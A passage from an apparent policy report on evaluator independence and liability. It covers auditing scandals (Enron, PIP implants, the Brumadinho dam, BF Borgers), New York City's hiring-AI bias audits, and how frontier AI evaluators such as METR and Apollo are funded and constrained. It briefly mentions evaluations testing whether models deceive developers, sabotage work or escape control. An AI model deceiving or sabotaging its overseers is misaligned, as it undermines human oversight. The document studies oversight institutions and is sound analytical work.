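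Ultramares lost money because it believed a document. The bookshop's owner never saw Corvid's report, and what she lost was a roomful of books. American judges are more generous about physical harm, and most of those who decide cases about careless inspections use section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law. It applies to anyone who performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people or their property. If that person's carelessness leads to physical harm, the victim can sue when at least one of these is true:

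- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The client owed the victim a duty, and the service provider had taken over that duty.
- The harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the service.

An inspector who carelessly approves a rotten telephone pole is liable to a traveller it falls on, even if the traveller has never heard of the inspector.

A contract can greatly narrow this duty. In *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla, et al* (Justice Roger Page, 2017), a party guest in Tennessee fell from a second-storey deck when the railing collapsed. The railing's builder had used nails meant for indoor finishing work. A home inspector hired by the owner had pushed on the railing, found it firm and reported no problem. The state's supreme court held that the inspector owed the guest no duty. Under his contract, he had to do only a visual inspection, not a check against the building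 code, and the report was for the client alone. Two of the five judges disagreed at least in part. The builder and the home's past and present owners had already settled with the guest.

Arkansas's supreme court was more favourable to the injured person in *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc* (1997). It held that a consulting firm that agrees to inspect a site for safety owes a duty to people injured there. The firm in this case had also agreed to keep the premises safe, which is a much larger promise than a visual check.

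Corvid's position is closer to the home inspector's. Halden left heating systems out of the contract, so Corvid never undertook to test them, and a court that followed the Tennessee ruling would probably dismiss the bookshop owner's claim. She might do better by challenging Corvid's description of the two irreversible mistakes as "minor", if turning off the boiler was a mistake of the same kind.

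#### A seal that sells the product

An evaluator takes on more legal risk when it lets a company use its name in marketing. A California woman slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day and was badly hurt. She had chosen the shoes partly because they carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. According to her complaint, Hearst took payment for the seal and had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

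In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation over shoes that carried its seal. Judge Ault wrote that Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to help sell the shoes, and so had to use ordinary care in issuing the seal. The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable, because the seal implied at most that Hearst had tested samples. It made no finding about the shoes themselves, because the trial judge had dismissed her claims against Hearst before anyone heard evidence, and the appeals court only revived two of them.

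Later judges have kept the ruling narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), another California court noted that *Hanberry* was the state's only reported decision holding a publisher liable for a product it had advertised. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a later case in which a certifier had allegedly labelled chickens "humanely raised" without good reason. The buyer could not rely on *Hanberry* because she had suffered no physical injury.

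A developer that displays an AI certificate to attract customers uses it much as the shoe seller used the seal. The bookshop's owner had not relied on any certificate herself, but the rule the court cited in *Hanberry* also protects third parties endangered by someone else's reliance. That rule would still require a false statement, which an evaluator can avoid by promising very little. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would leave licensed evaluators with almost no liability for catastrophes under any of these rules.

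### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, used the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as its auditor for 16 years. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client because its accounting was so aggressive. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. One of Andersen's own accounting specialists had objected to several of Enron's deals, and in March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

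Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, having overstated its profits for years. That autumn, as the SEC began to investigate, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and many clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had about 200 employees, down from about 85,000 worldwide.

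The charge that put Andersen out of business was for shredding documents, and no jury convicted it of auditing Enron badly. Its previous penalty for poor auditing was $7 million, in June 2001, for its work for another client, Waste Management. This was a record for a big accounting firm, but less than Andersen earned from Enron in two months.

Andersen's case suggests that reputation does not always keep evaluators honest. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the Houston partners who ran the Enron account had built their careers on it, while the harm from a scandal would fall on thousands of colleagues elsewhere. A large evaluator may depend little on any one client and still assign staff who depend on that client heavily. Andersen may not have been much worse than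 its rivals. The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found in 2004 that its large clients had to correct their accounts about as often as the large clients of other big accounting firms.

Enron's shares were worth more than $60 billion at their peak. Its investors recovered about $7.2 billion through a class action, nearly all of it from Enron's banks. Andersen's American firm contributed $72.5 million, or 1%. A judge approved the plan for dividing the money in September 2008, almost seven years after the bankruptcy.

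#### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress reacted much faster than the courts, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It requires a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose a listed company's auditor. An audit firm can't audit a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Anyone who destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The act also set up the PCAOB, whose inspections seem to have improved audits.

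Companies still pay their own auditors, as they did before Enron. The Illinois AI act also has the developer pay, but it lacks most of the safeguards added after Enron, since a developer's managers can choose the auditor and also buy consulting from it. Requiring a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor would probably help less with AI than with accounts, because directors answer to shareholders, who may lose nothing when an AI system harms someone outside the company.

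### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. EU law required it to hire a notified body, and it chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The inspectors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. American officials had publicly criticised PIP's manufacturing in 2000, and surgeons later reported publicly that its implants were rupturing unusually often. Inspectors from the French health authority uncovered the silicone in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. Its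 founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier should have done. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court replied that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court also said that certification is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can sue. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

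French patients had more success, but their cases took years. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and awarded about 1,700 women interim payments of €3,000 each. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, which meant the women might have to repay the money, but France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. Meanwhile, in a separate case, the Toulon court had ordered another €60 million in interim payments to 20,000 women. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. That was eleven years after the discovery of the fraud, and the court still had to work out what each woman had lost.

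TÜV Rheinland has maintained, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but a certifier is of limited use if it can't catch companies that try to deceive it. TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices, though EU rules now require notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers of these devices at least once every five years.

Of these cases, PIP provides the strongest argument for letting victims sue the evaluator, because for many women the certifier was the only defendant with any money. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered only women who had received their implants in France. A German patient challenged that limit, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU's ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to it.

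### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud buried the offices and canteen that the mine's owner, Vale, had placed below the dam. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 in sources that count two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified that the dam was stable.

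Vale chose and paid its certifiers. According to Brazilian prosecutors, TÜV SÜD took over the job after another engineering firm, Tractebel, would not certify the dam. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent certificates. According to an NYU Law summary, Vale also allegedly removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain the certificates. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the SEC's case, which concerned what it had told investors.

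TÜV SÜD's own calculations showed that the dam fell short of the recommended margin of safety. Engineers calculate this margin by dividing a dam's strength by the load on it, so a dam with a result below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD's result was about 1.09, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Press reports on the police investigation quoted a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign. He expected Vale to press it to sign anyway. He later told police that a Vale executive had asked him whether TÜV SÜD would sign or not, and that he had felt pressured. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the engineers switched to a faulty new method of calculation instead of refusing to sign.

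#### The cases in Brazil

Prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes in 2020, and five of its workers also faced charges, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). The charges against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD include 272 counts of homicide, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supports the victims' families. Hearings began only on 23 February 2026 and should last until 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026).

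Some of the Brumadinho prosecutions may end early. In June 2026 one of Brazil's highest courts restored Vale's former president as a defendant. The same judges were then due to consider requests from one Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers to end the prosecution (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*).

#### The cases in Germany

About 1,500 relatives, survivors and local authorities are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million over the Brumadinho dam collapse. Parents, children and partners of the dead are each asking for about €680,000, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), by Pogust Goodhead, one of the law firms representing the claimants. The judges have to apply Brazilian law, and they spent much of a three-day hearing in May 2026 on the content of that law.

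Knauth (2026) reported in *Unfall* that the court started to hear three engineers as witnesses on 2 December. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff told a German engineer about their doubts, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. The German engineer's alleged role matters because the claimants are suing the German parent company, while a Brazilian subsidiary issued the certificate. They also have to show that the certificate made a difference. They argue that without it there would have been evacuations, and people would have stayed out of the mine.

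TÜV SÜD has always denied liability, saying that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Its lawyers told the court in 2021 that Vale operated the dam and had already agreed to pay about €6 billion in damages, according to Euronews (2021). Any evaluator with a rich client could argue that the client was responsible and is already paying. That argument has some force when the only aim is to compensate the victims, but if courts accepted it generally, evaluators would have the least to fear from liability when they worked for the biggest companies.

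Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide and have not yet decided whether to charge him. They have until January 2029, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. In May 2026 they said they expected to finish around the end of the year.

Vale's payments have been much larger and quicker. It reached its main settlement with the Brazilian authorities two years after the collapse. But in July 2026 Brazil's prosecutor general argued for cancelling court decisions that require Vale to keep paying aid to people affected by the disaster, according to Brasil de Fato's *Julgamento no STF pode acabar com o auxílio aos atingidos pelo rompimento* (2026).

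### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a Colorado audit firm that grew quickly by serving many small listed companies. Its clients chose and paid it, as companies usually do with their auditors. According to Time, they included Donald Trump's social media company.

In May 2024 the SEC (2024) accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of a "massive fraud" that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. On Borgers's instructions, staff had copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened and reviews that nobody had done by a second senior auditor, which a firm must have before it can issue an audit report. In all, 369 clients relied on the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings used audits or reviews that broke the rules.

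The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both also accepted an immediate and permanent ban from auditing companies that report to the SEC. The penalties came to about $38,000 per client, so the ban was probably the heavier punishment.

The SEC announced no payment to investors. Honest clients had to find another auditor at short notice and pay again for work that BF Borgers had never done.

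The failure of the audit firm BF Borgers resembled that of the auditors in Gujarat who skipped their sampling. This kind of failure is the easiest to prove, because investigators only had to show that the working papers were fake, not that any client's accounts were wrong. This is another reason to require AI evaluators to keep full records.

### How the sanctions compare

| Case | What happened to the evaluator | Who paid the victims | How long it took |
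|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Lost its clients and closed; conviction later overturned | Mostly Enron's banks; 1% came from Andersen's American firm | Nearly 7 years to an approved plan for dividing the money |
| PIP implants | Owes damages in France; defeated Schmitt's claim in Germany; still certifies devices | TÜV Rheinland, for many women in France | 3 years to the first award; 11 years to the Paris ruling |
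| Brumadinho | Criminal charges in Brazil; stopped inspecting dams; €600 million claim undecided | Vale | 2 years to Vale's main settlement; nearly 8 years without a judgment against TÜV SÜD |
| BF Borgers | $14 million in penalties; permanent ban | Nobody, in the SEC's case | Less than a year after the last affected filings |

Damages are the only one of these sanctions that compensates victims, and they were very slow. A manager deciding whether to sign a doubtful certificate may well retire before a court rules on it. Delay also makes it harder for a small evaluator's victims to collect, since its owners have years to move their money elsewhere.

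The ban on BF Borgers was faster because the SEC controls who may audit the companies it regulates. Illinois has no equivalent power over its AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would create one for IVOs, though officials might be reluctant to use it in such a small market. A similar concern arose after Andersen closed, leaving four big accounting firms. In 2005 prosecutors had strong evidence that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. They agreed to defer prosecution, and later dropped the charge, in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Fear of losing another big firm was widely seen as part of the reason.

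Criminal charges are the most direct threat to the people who sign reports, who might otherwise lose only a bonus. But prosecutors have to prove what an individual knew, and an engineer who expects years in court may avoid the most dangerous dams. It would be unfortunate if the best AI testers avoided the most dangerous models for the same reason.

Loss of business destroyed Andersen within months but did much less harm to the two German certifiers, probably because their clients were buying something different. Companies hired Andersen partly to reassure investors, and after the shredding its signature had the opposite effect. A device maker needs a notified body's certificate to sell its product, and a certificate from TÜV Rheinland is as valid as any other. An AI developer that hires an auditor only because Illinois requires one is in much the same position.

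### Did the company's own liability deter the failure?

In all four cases, the assessed company was itself liable for the harm or the false accounts. This did not prevent the failure, for reasons that differed from case to case.

PIP had too little money for liability to matter much, and its founder was committing a deliberate fraud. Enron was rich on paper, but its executives were selling shares at inflated prices. When the company collapsed, the cost fell largely on shareholders, many of whom were also the victims. BF Borgers's clients were mostly small, and the SEC says the firm misled them about its work. Their managers could in principle face claims over false accounts, but that risk evidently didn't make them look closely at how their auditor worked.

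Vale's behavior is much harder to explain if liability makes companies want the truth from their evaluators. According to the SEC, Vale got rid of evaluators who threatened its certificates. Yet it had plenty of money, and it knew how serious a dam failure could be. In 2015 a dam belonging to Samarco, which Vale owned jointly with the mining company BHP, had collapsed and killed 19 people.

Part of the answer may be that Vale needed the certificate to keep the mine running. In the earlier model of Halden, a company prefers a lenient report when fixing the fault is expensive and the report is valuable. Suppose Vale's managers had put the chance of a collapse at 1% a year. With damages of $7 billion, the expected cost would have been $70 million a year, and closing a large mine could easily cost more. But the managers also didn't move the canteen, which would have been cheap and would have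 saved many lives. That suggests they did not really believe the dam would fail, or did not want to put in writing that it might, and liability has little effect on a risk that nobody in the company will admit to.

These cases do not prove that liability fails to deter, because people study them precisely because deterrence failed. If another mining company strengthened a dam because its certifier refused to sign, there would be no lawsuit and probably no news story. Brazilian prosecutors describe such a refusal by Tractebel, which is known only because the dam later collapsed.

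The same problem affects any conclusion about who should pay. If assessed companies pay 95% of certifiers, about 95% of scandals will involve a certifier paid that way, even if the arrangement does no harm. Public inspectors also fail, and French officials took years to notice what PIP was doing. To learn whether one arrangement fails more often than another, researchers have to count the successes too, as they could with factories in Gujarat and cars in Chile.

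## New York City's audits of hiring software

The longest record of compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. New York has no list of the employers the law covers, whereas the economists in Gujarat had a list of every factory that needed an audit. Researchers can therefore count the published audits in New York but can't tell how many are missing.

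### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores CVs, to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. As NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, these organisations have three duties:

- They must get a bias audit of the tool from an independent auditor at least once a year.
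- They must publish a summary of the results.
- They must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not make clear whether an employer that screens 1,000 people without an audit has committed one violation or 1,000.

Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if they helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the software company, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence or any particular training.

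The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. An employer can avoid the law by giving a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the software's score, and outsiders can't easily check whether the employer does so.

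### How an auditor measures bias

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs at a hospital, and its software advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so it is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

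American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under what is known as the four-fifths rule. The hospital's 0.75 is below that, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the hospital could publish the figure and continue to use the software. However, a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the published figure in a lawsuit against the hospital.

The ratio can also change a lot if some applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people, all women, applied to the hospital without giving their sex. The true ratio would be 0.56 if the software rejected them all and 1.19 if it advanced them all. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for the audits they could find, 83% of which lacked demographic data for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.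 When the researchers assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

### Employers are responsible, but developers have the data

Most employers rent their hiring software from its developer, called the vendor in this industry. The city regulates only the employers, partly because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's guidance that the vendor is "not responsible for a bias audit of the tool".

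Vendors often arrange audits, and presumably pay for them, because they can give one report to many customers. Of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found, five came from vendors. The city lets employers share an audit if each contributes any past data it has, according to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers often can't tell how many of the applicants in an audit applied to the employer that posted it, and the employer can publish its summary without disclosing who paid for the audit.

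When a vendor chooses the auditor, the city does not penalize the vendor if the audit is poor. The city could fine the employer, which may never have spoken to the auditor. The Illinois act on frontier AI avoids this split by requiring the developer, which has the model and the records, to hire the auditor.

A duty on developers alone would miss some discrimination in hiring, because employers set their own cut-off scores. Suppose half of men and half of women score above the median, but 20% of men and only 12% of women score above 80. The official impact ratio for women would be 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only people scoring above 80 would have a ratio of 0.6. A sensible law would probably make the vendor test the software and the employer test how it uses the scores.

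Courts may give vendors a duty of their own. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a software vendor, on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. If such claims succeed, vendors will have the same mixed incentives to test that Halden has.

### Counting the audits

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, and the sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent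 other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

The employers whose audits the students did not find have not necessarily broken the law. They might not use such software, might have decided that their software is not covered, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, since employers can email the notice to candidates instead. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit or notice can't tell whether the employer broke the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

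The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the software.

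Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one for a small group can be low by chance, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. But it does show that employers disclose some unfavorable ratios.

Some of the audits could not have found bias in any tool. If an employer has too little data on real applicants, the rules let its auditor use "test data" instead, with few requirements for where it comes from. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores. The auditors did not have to hide this, unlike those in Gujarat who passed off invented readings as real.

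### What auditors said about their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found little agreement on what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others helped clients prepare for the audit or advised them on reducing bias, and two said this work paid better than audits.

Many auditors had worked for their clients before. Two interviewees worried that the fee might compromise an auditor's independence. Another made a fair case for more flexibility, saying that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. But two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from much of this work. Some employers had asked another department in their own company to do the audit, which the city's definition of independence seems to rule out.

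Auditors also struggled to get data. Employers hired them, but vendors often had the records, and confidentiality agreements between employer and vendor could block access. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data. Another said that some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results looked bad. This may have been a sincere effort to find the cause, but it also gave those clients another chance to get a better result.

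Auditors had few standards to follow, so they had a lot of freedom over which data to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no records of applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly observe that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

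The researchers invited 42 people to be interviewed, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. Careless auditors were probably the least likely to accept, so the interviews may understate the problems.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. A helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

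The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the auditor's independence. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Because all 32 companies had published audits, they were probably trying harder to comply than many others.

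The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because the department had hardly looked for violations. Job applicants are also poorly placed to complain, because they rarely know what software an employer uses or how much weight the employer gives the score.

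It is unclear whether the department may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that it has this power but rarely uses it.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In February the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, according to NYC DCWP's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). The notices did not concern Local Law 144, but they show the department can contact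 a whole industry without waiting for complaints.

None of this has yet visibly changed how the city applies Local Law 144. In August 2026 the department's page on the law still listed only the 2023 rule. There appears to be no public record of a fine under the law, but the Comptroller described enforcement as "rare," so the city may have taken some action without publicizing it.

There also appears to be no record of an auditor being sanctioned. The law sets no penalty for auditors, and the department's complaint page is only for reports about employers and employment agencies. A lawsuit against an auditor is unlikely too, for the same reasons as in Corvid's case.

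### Why employers bought so few audits

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may not be covered by the city's law. The researchers could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

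Employers with good results had little to lose by publishing them, but for an employer with bad results, publishing could easily cost more than breaking the law. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.7 raised the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination suit by five percentage points, at an expected cost of $100,000. If the maximum fine for a year's violation was $547,500, the chance of that fine would have to exceed 18% for publishing to make financial sense. With almost no enforcement, a cautious lawyer might well advise against publishing.

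An employer could also avoid buying an audit by deciding that the law did not cover its software, and nobody was likely to challenge the decision. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools counts as a success if they were biased, unless the recruiters who replaced them were worse.

The law had some useful effects. It created a small market for auditors, one of whom told Groves and colleagues that audits had got clients to think about responsible AI. But the market rewarded firms that could satisfy the rule cheaply or sell consulting alongside audits. Employers could skip the audit altogether, so they had little reason to hire an auditor known for finding bias.

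Wright and colleagues recommend defining coverage by what the software does, regardless of how much an employer says it relies on the output. They also recommend requiring employers to send their audits to a public repository, so that officials could see who had failed to file. Illinois's numerical thresholds for frontier developers also leave less room to dispute who is covered.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers must give notice of automated hiring tools but, unlike employers in New York City, don't have to commission bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer that expects to be sued will therefore have a reason to test its software, but it won't have to hire an outsider to do it.

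## How evaluators of the most capable models are chosen and paid today

Employers in New York are legally required to buy an audit, but no American law will require one from a frontier developer until 2028, when the Illinois rule starts. Several developers already let outsiders test their models before release, but each one decides whom to invite, what to show them and how long to give them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

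Most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators in December 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, sometimes did not name the evaluators. A few evaluators publish some of their terms. The four in the table are funded in different ways.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What developers give it | Who can change or block a report |
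|---|---|---|---|
| METR, an American nonprofit | Donors, with some public money | Early access, records of models' reasoning, internal documents, free computing | Varies; OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions in June 2026 |
| Apollo Research, based in London | Developers, at market rates | Early access, records of models' reasoning | Not covered in its published norms |
| Irregular, a security company | Developers and venture capital investors | Early access | Apparently not public |
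| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Early access, including to safeguards | Mostly not public |

### METR and the right to publish

METR tests what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 *Updates*. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no pay for its evaluations and tests some models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement. It can test a model this way only after the developer has released it.

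METR therefore can't lose a fee by writing a harsh report, but it can lose access, and developers have used their control over access to set conditions on what it publishes. When it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it had no right to disclose what it found. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider those models "audited". After OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR removed some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, says that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

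In early 2026 METR got better terms for a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is frank about the concessions it made:

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.
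- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about this only if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The last concession disadvantages outsiders such as customers and insurers, who mostly want to know which developer is safer. METR openly explains that it makes this concession because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

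These terms did not become the norm. In June 2026 OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

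METR also reviews developers' own risk reports, and it has found a good safeguard for this work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. This makes it harder for a developer to show an evaluator one document and the public another.

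### Apollo Research and Irregular, which sell their services

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The ban on grants closes a loophole that the Illinois act may leave open. But clients still choose Apollo, and in Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory game, letting clients choose their auditor caused more leniency than having them pay the auditor.

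Apollo also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. As worded, the rule lets someone with shares in OpenAI evaluate Anthropic, although that person might gain from a bad report on Anthropic. The EU's rules for notified bodies are stricter, because they also require independence from the assessed company's competitors.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI, and Redpoint Ventures. There is no sign that having a shared investor has influenced a report, but Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which its large shareholders had invested. Apollo's norms concern individual staff and money from clients, so they would not cover a shared investor.

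### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so the institute has no developer fees to lose. Since November 2023 it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model before release, so it relies on invitations from developers, who could stop inviting it.

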